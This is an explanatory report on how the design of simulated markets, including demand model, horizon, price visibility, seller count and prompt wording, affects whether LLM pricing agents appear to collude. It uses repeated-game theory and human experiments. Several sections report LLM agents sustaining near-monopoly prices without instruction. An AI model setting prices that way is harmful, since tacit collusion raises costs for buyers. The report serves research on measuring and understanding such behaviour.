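# How the choice of economic environment shapes findings about collusion among LLM agents

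## What an experimenter must specify to build a market of LLM agents

A market of LLM agents is a computer simulation in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run competing firms. In each period, every firm's model receives a written description of its situation and replies with a price or a quantity. A separate program then calculates what each firm sold and earned. Researchers build these markets to learn whether firms that let AI set their prices would charge more than they would under competition, even if nobody told the AI to.

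Experiments with LLM agents have produced prices ranging from near-monopoly to competitive, and results differ even when the model and the market stay the same. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash set prices for both firms in a two-firm market. When the model set a price every period and read the full record of both firms' past prices, prices settled close to the monopoly level, which a single owner of both firms would choose. When it worked from a summary that left out the rival's prices, and issued a set of probabilities over possible prices only once every 50 periods, prices ended 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change, to the weight the prompt gave future profits. Both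 firms ran on a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, in the same kind of market. The average price was $1.80 when the prompt gave future profits nearly full weight, and $1.47, the competitive level, when it gave them none.

A report that a model "colludes" means little without the environment specification, which is everything the experimenter fixes before a run, including the market game, its parameters, the information shown, the horizon, the prompt and the agent's interface. A run is one complete simulated market from first period to last. LLM replies are partly random, so two runs of the same specification can end at different prices. Researchers therefore repeat each specification, five times in the Bichler comparison and ten in Keppo's. Each run counts as one independent observation because the periods within it depend on one another.

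### Prices, quantities and repetition

In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much each firm sells. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and total output determines a single market price. Both games have two benchmark prices. The Nash price is the price in equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. The joint-profit price maximizes the firms' total profit and is the price a single owner of all the firms would set.

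Whether a price looks collusive depends on which game the firms play. Suppose two firms make an identical good at a cost of $1 a unit, and buyers take 13 − P units in total when the price is P dollars. A single owner would charge $7, sell 6 units and earn $36. If the firms compete on price (the Bertrand game), each can take every customer by undercutting any rival price above $1, so the Nash price is $1. If they compete on quantity (the Cournot game), each produces 4 units in equilibrium and the price is $5. Each firm then earns $16 and can't earn more by changing only its own quantity. With the same firms, costs and buyers, a price of $5 is therefore the competitive outcome in the Cournot game but two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price in the Bertrand game.

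In a Cournot experiment, holding back output corresponds to charging a high price. In the five-firm markets of *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), the four largest firms produced less than their Nash quantities, and average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash level.

Even the list of permitted prices changes the benchmark. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets, firms sold identical goods and chose from a grid of 21 prices, from 0.10 (their cost) to 0.36 (the most buyers would pay). With two firms, the lowest three prices are all equilibria. If both firms charge the price two steps above cost, neither gains by dropping one step, because its sales would double but its margin would halve. With three or more firms, only the lowest two prices are equilibria.

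Experiments repeat the single-period game, which economists call the stage game, for hundreds of periods. Repetition lets a firm respond to its rival's last move, so a price cut that raises profit today may lower it later. Whether that risk can keep prices high depends on the number of periods the agents expect (the horizon) and the weight, from 0 to 1, that a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's (the discount factor). Keppo's patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and the myopic ones had 0. In these studies, the Nash price always refers to the stage game, though the repeated game may have other equilibria with higher prices.

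### The logit duopoly

Many of the LLM pricing experiments share one market, a Bertrand duopoly (a market with two firms) with "logit" demand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to study Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps running estimates of what each price will earn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, carried it over to LLMs, and others followed them. Each product has a pull on buyers that rises with its quality a and falls with its price p. For firm 1 the pull is

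v₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ)

and the firm's share of all potential buyers is its own pull divided by the sum of the pulls, including the pull of buying nothing:

q₁ = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + exp(a₀/μ))

Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − c) × q₁. The usual settings are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1.

Product quality, a, is roughly what the good is worth to buyers, in the same units as the price. A firm with better quality can charge more and keep its customers. The outside option, a₀, is the appeal of not buying. It limits the two firms' profits even when they set prices jointly, because buyers leave the market as both prices rise. The larger the differentiation parameter, μ, the less buyers respond to a gap between the two prices. When μ is 0.25, a firm that is ten cents cheaper than its rival sells about one and a half times as much; when μ is 0.05, it sells more than seven times as much. As μ shrinks toward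 zero, the market approaches the winner-takes-all game with identical goods. The parameter c is the cost of making a unit.

Both benchmarks follow from these numbers. At the Nash price, each firm's margin over cost equals μ/(1 − q), where q is its share of potential buyers. At the joint-profit price, the margin equals μ divided by the share of potential buyers who buy nothing. The two prices are about $1.473 and $1.925, which papers round to $1.47 and to $1.92 or $1.93. Out of every 100 potential buyers, each firm serves 47 at the Nash price and earns about $22. At the joint-profit price, each serves only 36 but earns about $34, and the number who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27. Each firm can gain by undercutting the joint-profit price. If one drops to about $1.66 while the other holds, it earns about $41 and its rival $20, which is less than either would earn at the Nash price.

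Adding sellers changes both the Nash price and the joint-profit price, so raw prices are hard to compare between markets with different numbers of sellers. In the four-firm version used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05.

### The price-elevation index

To compare markets, researchers place a price on a scale between the two benchmarks:

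price-elevation index = (price − Nash price) / (joint-profit price − Nash price)

On the index, 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Percentages above Nash can mislead by making high prices look modest. Keppo and colleagues describe their patient agents' prices as 22 percent above the competitive level. The monopoly price in this market is only 31 percent above that level, and the agents reach about 0.73 on the index. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that a price of $1.646 in the same duopoly is 11.75 percent above Nash and 0.38 on the index.

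Calvano's group and Lee build the index from profits instead, which can give a different score for the same prices. Two firms that both charge $1.80 score 0.72 on price and 0.90 on profit, because profit hardly changes as the price nears its most profitable level. Beyond that level, profit falls while the price index keeps rising. When Lee ran a market with four copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, prices rose above the monopoly level and the firms captured none of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Judged by the profit index alone, those markets would look competitive.

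How close to monopoly the agents appear can vary considerably depending on whether a study reports prices or profits, and whether it takes the mean or the median across runs. Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and found a mean price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72, or 0.70 and 0.55 on the index. The mean profit in the same runs works out to 0.43 on the profit version of the index. Their own summary, "about halfway to monopoly", is fair given all three values.

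### One period in the life of an agent

An LLM has no memory of earlier calls, so a pricing agent's only continuity comes from text that the surrounding program saves and feeds back. In the design of Fish and colleagues, which later studies adapted, the prompt for each period opens with a goal in everyday language, to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gives the unit cost and the most any customer would pay. Two short files that the model wrote in the previous period follow, one of plans and one of insights, and then a record of the firm's own price, sales and profit and the competitor's price for up to 100 past periods.

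One published example shows an agent at period 10. Its insights file contains the advice to stay 25 to 50 cents below the competitor. In the first round on record, the firm charged $1.50 against the competitor's $3.75, sold 88.07 units and earned $44.04. By round 8 both firms charged $1.85, and in round 9 both charged $1.80, and each sold 40.83 units and earned $32.66. The model reads this material, writes out its observations, rewrites both files and ends with a single number, its price. The program extracts that price, collects the other firm's, puts both into the demand formula, and adds the resulting sales and profits to the record for period 11. Neither agent sees the formula or is told that its competitor is also a machine, and the two can communicate only through their prices.

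The agent interface consists of the form of the history, the memory, the form of the answer and how often the program asks for one. It varies a good deal between studies. Lee shows the model 20 past periods and limits the plan and the insight to 40 words each. Keppo's program gives the model back its last declared pricing strategy and states the discount factor as a number. In some of Bichler's markets, the model answers with probabilities, and the program draws prices from them until the next call. Experimenters also vary settings that look too minor to matter. Fish's team multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, because an LLM, unlike a Q-learning program, might respond to the size of the numbers.

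### The choices

| Choice | What the experimenter decides | Settings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Market game | Whether firms set prices, set quantities or bid | Bertrand, Cournot, auctions |
| Demand | How buyers respond to prices, and what production costs | Logit demand; identical goods with the cheapest seller taking all |
| Horizon | How long the run lasts, and what the prompt discloses about it | 200 periods that the prompt calls "an unknown number"; up to 1,000 periods with an early stop once prices settle |
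| Information | Rival-price visibility (whether an agent sees competitors' prices) and the form of the history | Full record of 20 or 100 periods; summary of the firm's own results |
| Prompt | The goal, its wording and any stated patience | Long-run profit; discounted profit |
| Number and mix of sellers | How many firms compete and what runs each one | Two to five firms; self-play, in which every firm has the same model, interface and prompt; mixed markets |
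| Messaging | Whether agents can write to each other | None in the pricing studies above; open channels in some simulated businesses |
| Outcome measure | Which index, over which periods | Price or profit; last 50 periods, or final third of the run |

Two studies seldom differ in only one design choice. Lee used Fish's market and prompt structure but doubled the number of firms, cut the history to a fifth of its length, shortened the notes, and used other models with reasoning set to the minimum. If prices differ between the two studies, the comparison cannot show which change was responsible. Experiments that change one choice and hold the rest fixed therefore provide stronger evidence, and comparisons across studies are mostly useful for suggesting what to test next.

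### High prices, tacit collusion and agreements

A supracompetitive price is any price above the Nash price of the stage game, whatever its cause. Tacit collusion is supracompetitive pricing that firms sustain without an agreement or messages, usually because each expects the others to punish a price cut. A high average price does not establish tacit collusion, because sellers can also set high prices when they search badly or stop experimenting too soon. In Lee's GPT markets, the high prices brought the firms no extra profit, so they look more like the result of error than of a successful cartel.

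In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. None of their LLM markets fully converged to the competitive equilibrium that human traders come close to in the same setting. They argue that if LLMs miss the competitive outcome there, a price above it is weaker evidence of collusion than standard economic reasoning would suggest. Keppo and colleagues look for prices that are both stable and above the Nash equilibrium. This test excludes prices that keep fluctuating, but two agents could pass it without colluding if they were stuck at a high price because they explored too little.

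Liability under competition law depends instead on whether the firms reached an agreement. According to *Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2021), courts define an agreement as a "meeting of minds" in the United States and a "concurrence of wills" in the European Union. On Harrington's account, the law forbids the process by which firms reach such an understanding, not high prices themselves. Two pricing agents that never exchange messages could therefore cost buyers as much as a cartel would without meeting these definitions.

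Fish and colleagues deliberately use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, to mean supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without any human having designed them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the phrase because of its legal connotations and write about "price regimes" instead.

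## What repeated-game theory predicts for each choice

Repeated-game theory explains when the threat of punishment is strong enough to keep prices high. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the standard account, in which a firm compares the immediate gain from a price cut with the later loss from retaliation. Most of an experimenter's choices change either the gain or the loss, so the theory predicts their effects before anyone runs a model.

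### How patient the firms must be

Suppose two firms charge the joint-profit price and plan to go on doing so until somebody undercuts, after which both will charge the Nash price for ever. Let π_C be a firm's profit per period while both hold the price, π_D the most it can earn in one period by cutting while its rival holds, π_N its profit at the Nash price, and δ the discount factor. A firm that never cuts earns

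π_C + δπ_C + δ²π_C + … = π_C / (1 − δ)

A firm that cuts earns π_D once and π_N in every later period, which is worth π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ). Holding the price is at least as good as cutting it when δ is no lower than

δ* = (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

The numerator is the one-period gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus the loss in each period of punishment.

The table applies the formula to three duopolies. The two with identical goods use the earlier example, in which buyers buy 13 − P units and each unit costs $1 to make. The logit row uses the usual settings and shows profit per 100 potential buyers.

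| Duopoly | Profit at joint-profit price | Best one-period cheat | Nash profit | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods, price setting | $18 | just under $36 | $0 | 1/2 |
| Identical goods, quantity setting | $18 | $20.25 | $16 | 9/17, about 0.53 |
| Logit demand, price setting | $33.75 | $41.17 | $22.29 | about 0.39 |

The usual logit market is the easiest of the three to collude in. Undercutting there raises profit by only 22 percent, because many buyers stay with the other product, while a return to the Nash price lowers it by a third. With identical goods, undercutting doubles profit. In the Cournot game, a firm that cheats produces 4.5 units instead of 3 and raises its profit by just 12.5 percent, but the punishment lowers profit by only 11 percent. Ivaldi and colleagues call the effects of product differentiation and quantity setting ambiguous because each weakens both the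 temptation to cheat and the punishment, and only a calculation shows which effect is larger. In the logit market, the threshold also depends on the differentiation parameter μ. It rises to about 0.43 when μ is 0.05 instead of 0.25, and approaches 1/2 as the products become identical.

These thresholds assume that firms punish by returning to Nash, and harsher punishments can lower them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a chapter of game-theory course notes, describes a "carrot and stick" plan in which firms flood the market for one period after any deviation and then resume cooperating. A firm that refuses to flood the market sets off another round of punishment. In the Cournot example, each firm would produce 5 units during the punishment, the price would fall to $3 and each would earn $10. A firm that cheats then gains $2.25 today and loses $8 tomorrow, so a discount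 factor of 9/32, or 0.28, is enough to sustain collusion. A similar plan in the logit duopoly, with one period of prices about two cents below cost, lowers the threshold to about 0.21. The threshold for price setting with identical goods stays at 1/2, because Nash profit is already zero and no punishment can push a firm below what it gets by selling nothing. Collusion is still easiest to sustain in the logit market, but it is now easier in the Cournot market than under price setting with identical goods.

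Firms too impatient to sustain the joint-profit price may still sustain a lower one. Keppo and colleagues prove, for a duopoly with linear demand, that the threshold (the minimum discount factor needed to sustain a price) rises with the price. The same holds in the logit duopoly, where a discount factor of 0.2 supports a price of about $1.73, or 0.57 on the price-elevation index. With identical goods and a continuous range of prices, the only equilibrium price at any discount factor below 1/2 is cost. So if an experimenter gradually lowers the agents' patience, the highest price that theory supports falls gradually in the logit duopoly but drops suddenly to cost when goods are identical. Keppo and colleagues' prompts specify a discount factor of 0.95, which is far above every threshold in the table.

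### Benchmarks and price grids

A price that counts as competitive in the Cournot game can look collusive in the Bertrand game, as the $5 example showed, and the size of the gap depends on the measure. Suppose the market price equals 2 minus total output, and each unit costs $1. The joint-profit price is $1.50 in both games, but the Nash price is $1.33 if the firms choose quantities and $1 if they choose prices. An average price of $1.40 is 5 percent above Nash in the Cournot game and 40 percent above it in the Bertrand game, an eightfold difference. On the index, the same price scores 0.4 and 0.8, a twofold difference.

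*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that if buyers in a logit market must buy from one of the sellers, demand never shrinks as both prices rise together. The joint-profit price is then infinite, so every finite price scores zero on the index.

A list of permitted prices creates a different problem, since it adds equilibria above cost. The extra equilibria on the 21-price grid of Bichler and colleagues follow from a general condition. Suppose n sellers of identical goods all charge a price k steps above cost, with each step worth s, and share D buyers equally. Each earns ksD/n. A firm that drops one step takes every buyer and earns (k − 1)sD. It has no reason to drop as long as

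k ≤ n / (n − 1)

The limit is 2 for two firms, which gives the three equilibria already described. For more than two firms, it lies between 1 and 2, which leaves two equilibria.

This matters more when the grid is coarser. With 21 prices, two firms charging two steps above cost are 10 percent of the way from cost to the monopoly price. With six prices, they are 40 percent of the way. An experimenter who measured from cost would then record substantial price elevation, even though the firms were playing a one-period equilibrium that does not depend on threats.

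### A known last period, a random end and slow repricing

If everyone knows which period is the last, and the stage game has a single equilibrium, as the logit duopoly does, theory predicts Nash prices in every period, however long the run. In the last period, neither firm can be punished later for cutting its price, so both charge the Nash price. In the period before, both know that the Nash price will follow whatever they do, so a price cut can't reduce their later profits, and they charge the Nash price then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

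The prediction is exact but fragile, because it depends on tiny gains. If a rival in a 300-period logit market with no discounting holds the joint-profit price until somebody undercuts it, a firm's best reply is to cooperate for 299 periods and undercut in the last. That final undercut adds $7.42 per 100 potential buyers to a total of about $10,125, or 0.07 percent. Agents that overlook gains this small could keep prices high almost to the end.

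Price grids weaken the argument further, because unravelling depends on the last period having only one equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues' 21-price grid has three. In the best, each of the two firms earns 13 per period, and in the worst, each earns nothing. The firms can finish at the best equilibrium if neither has undercut the monopoly price, and at the worst if either has. Undercutting gains a firm 117, exactly what it would lose by giving up 13 in each of nine final periods. So without discounting, the two firms could hold the monopoly price until nine periods before an announced end.

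When the end is random, no period is known in advance to be the last. If the market continues after each period with probability h, a firm weighs next period's profit by h, so h acts as the discount factor. If the firm also discounts future profit, its effective discount factor is h times its own. A 5 percent chance of stopping after each period is thus equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95, and such a market lasts 20 periods on average. In the logit duopoly, a 40 percent chance of another period would be enough to sustain the joint-profit price, though the market would last fewer than two periods on average. A prompt that describes the horizon only as "unknown" gives no value for h, so the prediction depends on the value the model uses.

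Collusion is harder to sustain when firms change their prices less often, just as it is when they are less patient. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when prices stay fixed for T periods, a firm that undercuts the collusive price gains extra sales for T periods before its rivals can respond. The minimum discount factor needed for collusion between two sellers of identical goods therefore rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T). Some of Bichler and colleagues' agents issue new instructions only once every 50 periods, which raises the minimum to 0.986 with identical goods and 0.98 in the logit duopoly. In the logit market, a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 could not sustain the joint-profit price once the interval reached 19 periods. An experimenter who lengthens the interval to reduce the number of model calls therefore also makes collusion harder in theory.

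### Hidden prices

A firm can punish a rival for cheating only if it can detect the cheating. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information*, analysed firms that choose quantities and see the market price but not one another's output. Random changes in demand also move the price, so a low price might mean weak demand or a rival that overproduced. The firms cooperate until the price falls below a trigger level, return to Nash output for a fixed number of periods, and then resume cooperation. Price wars occur from time to time even though no firm cheats, because if the firms kept cooperating after low prices, cheating would go unpunished.

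Ivaldi and colleagues work through a version with price setting. Two firms sell identical goods, each sees only its own sales, and in some periods demand disappears entirely. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or no buyers came. If demand vanishes with probability z and the punishment is permanent, collusion requires

δ(1 − z) ≥ 1/2

If one period in ten is blank, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If half are blank, no discount factor below 1 is enough. Patient firms can deter cheating with shorter price wars. At a discount factor of 0.95 with one period in ten blank, two-period wars are enough, and they cost the firms about 16 percent of the profit they would make if they could see each other's prices.

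Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the most profitable symmetric equilibria in Green and Porter's model and found that firms need only two levels of output. Their *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) extended the approach to repeated games in general, where this "bang-bang" property reappears. Collusion of this kind would show up as jumps between restraint and punishment rather than gradual drift.

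None of this applies directly to the usual LLM duopoly, where demand has no random part. As Ivaldi and colleagues note, a firm in a market without demand shocks can detect any price cut from its own sales. If both firms hold the logit joint-profit price and one drops to $1.66, the other's sales fall from 36 to 22 per 100 potential buyers, and only the rival's price can explain the fall. A firm that knew the demand formula could calculate that price exactly. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect that hiding rivals' prices would lower the sustainable price in this market. If hiding them does lower prices, the agents are failing to infer price cuts from their own sales or failing to act on that inference.

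Keppo and colleagues model that failure by assuming that a firm with poor data notices a price cut only with some probability. Their model permits a cut only to the Nash price. If a firm can instead make the most profitable cut, the logit profits imply that a 50 percent chance of detection raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.56, and a 25 percent chance raises it to 0.72, which is still below 0.95. It makes sense that a lower chance of detection raises the threshold, but that chance describes how well the agent reads its sales figures and can't be derived from the market.

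Secrecy can also help a cartel. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) describe how members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator and secretly entered their sales, so that each learned only the total. In their model, each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others'. Detailed figures on rivals' sales would show a firm when entering a rival's market would be most profitable. The usual LLM duopoly has a single market and unchanging demand, so such information would reveal little. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite a proof that full transparency is best for collusion in repeated Cournot competition and in Bertrand competition with differentiated products, provided demand is linear. Logit demand is not linear, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

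The information firms have also affects whom they can punish. In the markets Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied, prices are private but every firm's sales are public, and collusion requires punishing some firms more heavily than others. An experimenter who shows agents their rivals' market shares instead of their prices changes both the kind and the amount of evidence available to them.

### More sellers

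Each additional seller makes cheating more attractive, because a firm gives up a smaller share of the joint profit and can take buyers from more rivals. For identical goods and price setting, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n. The same calculation for the other two markets gives these values:

| Sellers | Identical goods, price setting | Identical goods, quantity setting | Logit demand, price setting |
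|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With two sellers of identical goods, collusion requires slightly more patience when they set quantities than when they set prices. With three or more sellers, it requires less, so the result of comparing the two games can depend on how many firms the experimenter includes.

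Adding sellers also changes the benchmark prices. For three firms in the usual logit market, *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) puts the Nash price at $1.37 and the price that maximizes joint profit at $2.00. Three firms charging $1.47 would therefore score about 0.16 on the index, while two firms charging the same price would score zero.

Yet if agents really have a discount factor of 0.95, going from two sellers to five should not make the joint-profit price unsustainable in any of these markets. Even when sellers set prices for identical goods, that would take more than 20 of them. A fall in price over that range needs another explanation, such as larger groups finding it harder to reach a common understanding. Ivaldi and colleagues consider that idea intuitive but found little economic literature on it.

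### What the theory leaves open

The thresholds show only when a high price can last. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible pattern of profits can be an equilibrium outcome, provided each player gets more than it could secure against hostile rivals. In the logit duopoly at a discount factor of 0.95, the firms could charge the Nash price, the joint-profit price or any price in between forever. They could also take turns charging the lower price. Bichler and colleagues call this "an existence theory, not a selection theory", and Ivaldi and colleagues likewise say that theory does not predict which equilibrium will emerge.

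When agents are patient, an average price can't confirm or refute the theory, since index values of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all consistent with it. The theory is easier to test where it allows only one outcome. In the logit market, agents that care only about the current period should charge the Nash price, and so should agents that know they are in the last period.

To predict a particular price, a researcher also needs an account of how the agents learn or reason. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* provides one for the logit duopoly by considering only domination-avoiding learners, and concludes that they cannot collude. The folk theorem still holds in that market, so collusive equilibria exist, but these learners don't reach them.

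The wording of a prompt affects the theory's prediction only if it changes the profits, the information or the weight on the future. An instruction to maximize long-run profit implies a higher discount factor than an instruction to maximize this period's profit. In some runs, Fish and colleagues multiplied every money amount by 10, which doesn't affect the prediction because the factor cancels out of the formula for δ*. A paraphrase that keeps the same goal and facts doesn't affect it either, so if either kind of change moves prices, the effect must come from the agent.

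Patient agents are not necessarily irrational if a prompt phrase about avoiding price wars raises their prices. Their repeated game can have many equilibria, and the phrase might lead each model to expect restraint from the other, much as human negotiators may settle on a round number. The theory allows for such an effect but does not predict its size or direction. If agents care only about the current period, the logit market has a single equilibrium, so the phrase cannot influence which equilibrium they reach. If it still raises their prices, they are either misjudging the market or not pursuing the goal the prompt gave them.

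## What human subjects and older pricing algorithms showed about the same choices

In repeated-game theory, patient firms can usually sustain a wide range of prices. Laboratory markets show which of those prices people reach. In experiments that Fouraker and Siegel published in 1963, students sat in separate cubicles, read their possible profits from printed tables, chose prices or quantities, and received cash in proportion to what their firms earned. *Tacit Collusion: The Neglected Experimental Evidence* (Engel 2015) combined 657 treatments from 140 papers on such experiments. Each treatment is one specification of the economic environment, with people making the choices instead of software.

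### People colluded more when they set prices

*Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (Suetens and Potters, 2007) compared the two games using four studies that ran both: Fouraker and Siegel, Davis (2002), Altavilla and colleagues (2006), and Huck, Normann and Oechssler (*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, 2000). Each study had a basic version, in which people saw only the total or average of their rivals' choices, and a detailed version, in which they could also learn what each rival did and earned. The table gives average prices on the price-elevation index. A negative score means prices were below the Nash price.

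| Study | Firms | Quantity setting, basic | Quantity setting, detailed | Price setting, basic | Price setting, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel | 2 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Fouraker and Siegel | 3 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Huck and colleagues | 4 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Davis | 4 | 0.14 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Altavilla and colleagues | 2 | −1.30 | −1.88 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

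Price setters scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception and the narrowest of the nine gaps both come from four-firm markets with basic information, and either could be due to chance.

Suetens and Potters note that theory predicts the opposite. In the four-firm markets of Huck and colleagues, the lowest discount factor that sustains the price that maximizes joint profit is 0.57 for quantity setters and 0.70 for price setters, so quantity setters should have found it easier to collude.

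One possible reason for the mismatch is how firms respond to each other. When one firm raises its price, its rival usually profits most by raising its own price too, but when one firm cuts its output, its rival profits most by producing more, which undoes the restraint. Suetens and Potters also consider whether people drift towards the low end of the permitted range, where the Nash choice often lies in both games. A low price is competitive and a low quantity is collusive, so the position of the Nash choice could affect the two games differently. But the gap was clearest in later rounds, when people had had time to learn, which counts against that explanation.

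Huck and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that price setting is more competitive than quantity setting. Over the last 20 periods of their basic version, price setters charged 45.23 on average, while the market price under quantity setting was 76.30. Both conclusions are correct, because price setters charged less in absolute terms but stayed above their Nash price of 39.25, while the price under quantity setting was slightly below its Nash level of 76.50.

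Engel's index measures collusion from the price at which supply equals demand, and this choice of starting point strongly affects the scores. In one of Fouraker and Siegel's three-firm markets, firms produced 48.1 units, compared with a market-clearing quantity of 60, a Nash quantity of 45 and a collusive quantity of 30. Engel scores this as 40 percent collusion, but measured from the Nash quantity the score is −21 percent. On Engel's scale, two firms that sell identical goods and play Nash score 67 percent if they set quantities, but zero if they set prices and have constant costs. Price setters still averaged 53 percent across the literature, against 45 percent for quantity setters, though the difference is not statistically significant once Engel allows for similarities among treatments from the same paper.

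### Two sellers, four sellers and long runs

Collusion among people fades quickly as sellers are added. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran Cournot markets with two to five firms in a single design. They found some collusion with two firms, output close to Nash with three, and no collusion with four or five. Price setters show a similar pattern. In Fouraker and Siegel's detailed version, a third seller lowered the average index from 0.52 to 0.18. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites four later Bertrand studies in which duopolies were also the least competitive.

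The drop is in the direction theory predicts, but in Cournot markets each added seller raises the discount factor required for collusion too little to explain a drop this large. The difficulty of coordinating a larger group is a more likely reason.

Engel's index falls from 56 percent with two sellers to 30 percent with four, but part of that fall may come from how the index is calculated. In a Cournot market with identical goods, it would fall from 67 to 40 percent even if every seller played the Nash equilibrium.

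Whether an experiment finds competition or collusion can depend on how long it runs. Friedman, Huck and colleagues let Cournot markets run for 1,200 periods. Output was very competitive at first, but behaviour changed after about 100 periods and output eventually fell far below the Nash level. Their fitted models suggest that people stopped copying the most profitable rival and began to punish and forgive one another. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same shift in duopolies, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, even after 1,200 periods.

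### Seeing rivals' choices and profits

George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion, which implies that more information about rivals should raise prices. Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model of imitation implies the opposite for firms that set quantities. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most, so if its rivals copy it, total output rises and the price falls, even below the Nash level.

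Huck and colleagues tested the two ideas with 96 people in four-firm markets that everyone knew would last 40 periods. Each person had a calculator that worked out profits and the best reply to any average choice by the rivals. Some groups also saw each rival's previous choice and profit. Among quantity setters, this extra information lowered the average price over the last 20 periods from 76.30 to 52.17, and every group that had it produced more than every group that didn't. Among price setters, the average price fell from 45.23 to 41.33, a difference that could be due to chance.

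These results favour imitation over Stigler's argument, at least for quantity setters. They don't show the effect of seeing rivals' prices alone, because Huck and colleagues revealed choices and profits together, and imitation depends on knowing who earned most. The effect also varies across studies. In Fouraker and Siegel's price-setting duopolies, the average index was 0.52 with more detail and 0.24 with less. Engel finds somewhat less collusion when people receive very little feedback, but the effect disappears in the more cautious analysis.

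Evidence from a real market supports Stigler. Huck and colleagues cite Albæk and colleagues (1997), who found that prices in the Danish concrete industry rose by 15 to 20 percent after the competition authority began publishing individual firms' transaction prices.

### Known and random endings

Most experiments on the effect of the time horizon use the prisoner's dilemma, which reduces the pricing game to two options. Each player earns more by defecting (undercutting) whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate (hold the high price) than if both defect.

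Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of a known length. When there was a three-in-four chance of another round, people cooperated 38 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in single-round games. Games of a known length produced less cooperation than randomly ending games with the same average length, and in their last round people behaved much as they did in single-round games. Dal Bó also used two slightly different sets of payoffs. With a one-in-two chance of another round, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under only one of them. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of cases under that set, compared with under 3 percent under the other.

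People's cooperation depended more on the chance of another round as they gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, most of whom had played many separate games. They estimated that raising the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 percent would increase first-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 in their fifteenth. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 34 percent in the first game to 14 percent in the seventh, while it stayed near 50 percent where cooperation was an equilibrium.

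Cooperation rates varied widely around that average. In three treatments with a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperation was an equilibrium, yet the rates in the seventh game were 87, 70 and 30 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain much of this variation with a model in which a player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. They calculate how likely the other player must be to cooperate for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. Cooperation is common only when that minimum probability is low.

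In the usual logit duopoly, if firms choose between the joint-profit price and the Nash price and the discount factor is 0.95, cooperating is worthwhile for a firm even if it sees only about a 5 percent chance that its rival will cooperate. Experienced people often cooperate under such conditions, though a firm with many possible prices must also work out which high price its rival has in mind.

When a game has a known last round, people give up cooperation only slowly, though in theory they should not cooperate at all. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had people play 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder.

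| Version | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 4% |
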